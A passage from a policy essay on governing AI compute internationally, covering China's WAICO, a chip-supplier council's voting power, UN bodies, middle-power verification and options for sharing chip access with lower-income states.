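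A joint body could protect its members somewhat. If any two of three members could carry a decision, China could reverse many decisions by changing one vote, so it would put pressure on the most exposed member. A larger group with a secret ballot would give China no obvious target. Members could also keep common stocks of yttrium and magnets, and share the losses when China punished one of them. Without such a promise, Japan would bear the losses from a decision in which it had only one vote.

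### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's institutional answer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan among them. Twelve of the first signatories were Asian and ten were African, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed by the end of July, and the ministry later counted 38 founding members.

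President Xi called the organisation an answer to the call of the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The organisation is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), though the agreement includes a promise to support the UN's work.

The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) goes through the agreement article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. It will train officials and engineers, coordinate technical standards, encourage open-source development, and match members that need AI services with members that supply them. Any state may apply, without meeting any criteria, and a council of all members approves applications. The council first tries for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting decide, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend.

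The council would control no chokepoint, although on paper its members would control its decisions jointly, since none has a veto. If all 38 founding members joined and voted, a decision would need 26 votes. By Coleman's measures, each member's power to prevent a decision would be about 0.40 and its power to bring one about would be about 0.007. China's vote would count the same as Togo's. But none of the functions Magliveras lists gives the council authority over Chinese chips, cloud services or rare earths, and China remains free to refuse them to any member.

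China would also have influence beyond its votes, as founder, host and probably a large contributor. The agreement allows money from companies and individuals as well as governments, if the council approves. Members' dues will follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, with possible adjustments for ability to pay.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved it on 6 November 2026, in a decision that *Beijing Daily* published. Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Magliveras worries that with only three members, two could form a quorum and one could carry a decision. One vote would be enough only if the other member abstained, since a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. Still, an organisation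 that began with three members would not be global, despite having "world" in its name.

The United States may make partners choose between Pax Silica and other AI initiatives. In August 2026 it was preparing to tell them that they must, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the draft letter calls signing Pax Silica incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan had signed both Pax Silica and another initiative. Nobody outside the State Department knew whether the letter would go out. Its wording is broad enough to cover a purely European or Asian initiative, which worries Brookings more than the choice between Washington and Beijing does.

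### What lower-income states ask for

Many of the governments that signed in Shanghai complain about more basic things than export licences. They want access to compute, money to pay for it, and seats in the bodies where others make the rules.

A UN Development Programme official told a UN meeting in 2026 that access to affordable computing power is one of the main divides in AI, according to the transcript. As a result, according to Ereli, about 5 per cent of people in many low-income countries use AI, compared with two-thirds or more in high-income ones.

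This leads to demands for funding. *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, calls AI a development issue first and warns of deeper dependence on foreign systems, some of them trained on developing countries' own data. According to a summary, the statement also asks for promises backed by finance and measurable progress. Civil society groups went further and asked for global commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure in the Global South, according to CADE, a digital governance project.

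The South Centre says that "a handful of large economies alone" cannot decide how to govern AI. Lean's *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026) reports that these groups say the emerging order has no legitimacy. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026) records that ministers at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 also called for cooperation to keep AI from concentrating power in a few nations.

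These demands can conflict. A government that gets free computing time from a donor has no say over when the donor stops, and one that wins a seat on a chip council may still be unable to afford a single cluster. India and the Gulf states can pay for computing and would gain most from seats, while Togo and Sudan need finance and electricity first.

### What the United Nations can do about compute

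In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI, neither of which can license, buy or withhold chips. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts who assess existing research and write a yearly report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others exchange views.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could usefully publish who has compute and who lacks it, much as CFG's consortium would. But it cannot make companies disclose their clusters, so it would depend on researchers' estimates and whatever governments chose to report.

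The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. It let lower-income states make their demands publicly in a forum that included the countries that hold the chips. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* explains that the Dialogue's mandate is to serve as a platform, and Magliveras doubts that it can lead to binding law. American policy makes binding law even less likely. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*.

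At the same summit, Guterres asked for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the whole sum would buy some 96,000 chips, or fewer than 1,000 each for 100 countries, with nothing left for buildings, power or staff. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The fund's target is less than 0.5 per cent of that.

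A thousand chips can still do a lot for a national university or weather service. The fund could also rent computing time to avoid construction costs. But it could not make Washington approve a sale or keep a rented account open, so it would increase its beneficiaries' compute but not their control over it.

### Middle powers as brokers and verifiers

If the great powers will not share decisions with outsiders, some middle powers might gain influence as intermediaries between them. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, develops this argument from the cases of South Korea, Singapore and India. Even the developers of advanced AI systems cannot fully explain how the systems reach their outputs, and the United States and China cannot reliably check each other's claims about them. Tran argues that authority therefore moves from those who understand the model to those who run trusted procedures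 for testing and certifying it. Tran compares this to how regulators approve medicines, using trials and later monitoring without knowing every cause of a drug's effects.

Tran finds that the three countries gain influence by delaying commitments, aligning with different powers on different issues, and translating between rival sets of rules. A country that both sides trust could also certify that each is keeping an agreement.

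The argument may work better for compute than for the models Tran has in mind, since inspectors can count chips without explaining what a model does. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, neither would want the other's officials in its data centres. Inspectors from Singapore and India could check the chips and power meters and report only whether each site had stayed under the limit. That would remove much of the panopticon effect in the superintelligence agreement, under which both powers receive everything inspectors learn.

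A neutral country is hard to find. South Korea, Singapore and India have all signed Pax Silica, and if the draft American letter became policy, they would have to leave it to join WAICO. China might not accept them as judges. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups but has much less technical capacity. One possible solution, borrowed from arbitration, is for each side to pick some of the inspectors and for the two to agree on a chair.

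A verifier that depends on American chips would also hesitate to report an American violation. Brookings notes that Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remains exposed to American law. Tran's argument has an internal tension too. Countries that hedge benefit from ambiguity because both powers keep courting them, but a verifier has to give a clear answer that will anger one of them.

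Brokers could make an agreement between the great powers possible, and they would learn a good deal about the world's compute. But they would not decide who gets chips, so an Indian inspector in Texas would change very little for a buyer in Nairobi who had been refused them.

### What wider membership would cost the suppliers

The group could include outsiders in more direct ways. The drawbacks are clearest in Belfield's group of five supplier states, where each member's power on both of Coleman's measures is 0.375 if three votes decide. All the figures below assume that the United States has given up its separate veto. If it kept the veto, none of these changes would let outsiders obtain a chip that Washington refused.

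With conditional entry, any state that met published criteria would join with a full vote. If ten joined, decisions would need eight of 15 votes, and each member's power would fall to about 0.21. The ten newcomers could outvote all five suppliers, which would have to release or withhold their own companies' products on the buyers' instructions. The suppliers could limit this loss of control by requiring a majority among suppliers as well as among all members. They would also lose the freedom to turn away a qualified state they disliked. If they barred WAICO members, the criteria would become a test of loyalty, and the group would lose most of the legitimacy that open entry was meant to bring.

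The drawbacks of reserved seats are more predictable. If states outside the supplier group elected four members of a nine-member council that decided by five votes, each member's voting power would be about 0.27. The five suppliers could still win every vote on which they agreed, and the outsiders would need at least one supplier's support to win. The suppliers would therefore lose influence only when they were divided, which is also when a refusal is hardest to justify. A larger drawback might be that if China or one of its partners won a seat, American officials would stop bringing intelligence to the meetings. A small panel of examiners approved by all members could read it instead.

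Under a guaranteed supply arrangement, the supplier states would keep every vote but set aside part of each year's chip production for states that met criteria fixed in advance. An independent official would apply the criteria, as the head of the IAEA does for the nuclear fuel bank. Manufacturers would lose little money because they would still sell the chips, though other customers would wait longer while chips were scarce. The main drawback for the supplier governments would be that they could no longer use those chips to win concessions in other disputes.

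| | Conditional entry | Reserved seats | Guaranteed supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders gain | A full vote, if they qualify | A few elected votes | Chips, but no vote |
| Each supplier's voting power, from 0.375 | About 0.21 with ten entrants | About 0.27 with four seats | 0.375 |
| Main cost to suppliers | Newcomers can outvote them | Less secrecy, and losses when divided | Less leverage, and longer queues |
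| Who gains most | States with strong regulators | States that can win elections | States that can pay |

Guaranteed supply would do little for poor countries unless somebody else paid. The UN's proposed $3 billion would buy 50,000 H100s a year for less than two years. Ereli supports an "AI Gavi", an idea from the New America writers Patricia Gruver-Barr and Gordon LaForge. Modeled on the alliance that finances vaccines for developing countries, it would assemble money, infrastructure and data for AI. Gavi's donors could attract manufacturers by promising to buy vaccines that poor countries could not otherwise afford. Demand for Nvidia's chips already exceeds supply, so a chip fund would need a reserved share of production as well as a budget.

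The suppliers would probably find guaranteed supply the easiest option to accept, because they could start small and keep their votes. It would also give buyers some protection from domination, since a buyer that met the criteria would not depend on anyone's goodwill. But the suppliers would still write the criteria, so it would help to reserve even two or three seats for outside states on the body that writes them. The suppliers would give up less that way than by reserving seats on the body that decides each licence.

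The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for several overlapping institutions because some tasks need nearly universal membership, while only a narrow coalition can manage others. A broad body could set the criteria for a narrower one to apply. The paper also warns that countries unhappy with one institution can turn to another or found a rival, which is roughly what happened in Shanghai.

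China is the hard case for all of these schemes because it is the main target of the controls. Suppliers that published entry criteria would have to say how China could meet them. If the criteria required inspections of its data centres and limits on military use, China could choose whether to accept, and would probably demand the same of the United States. If no conduct would ever be enough, entry would depend on being an ally, and China would have little reason to do anything except build its own tools until it no longer needed the suppliers.
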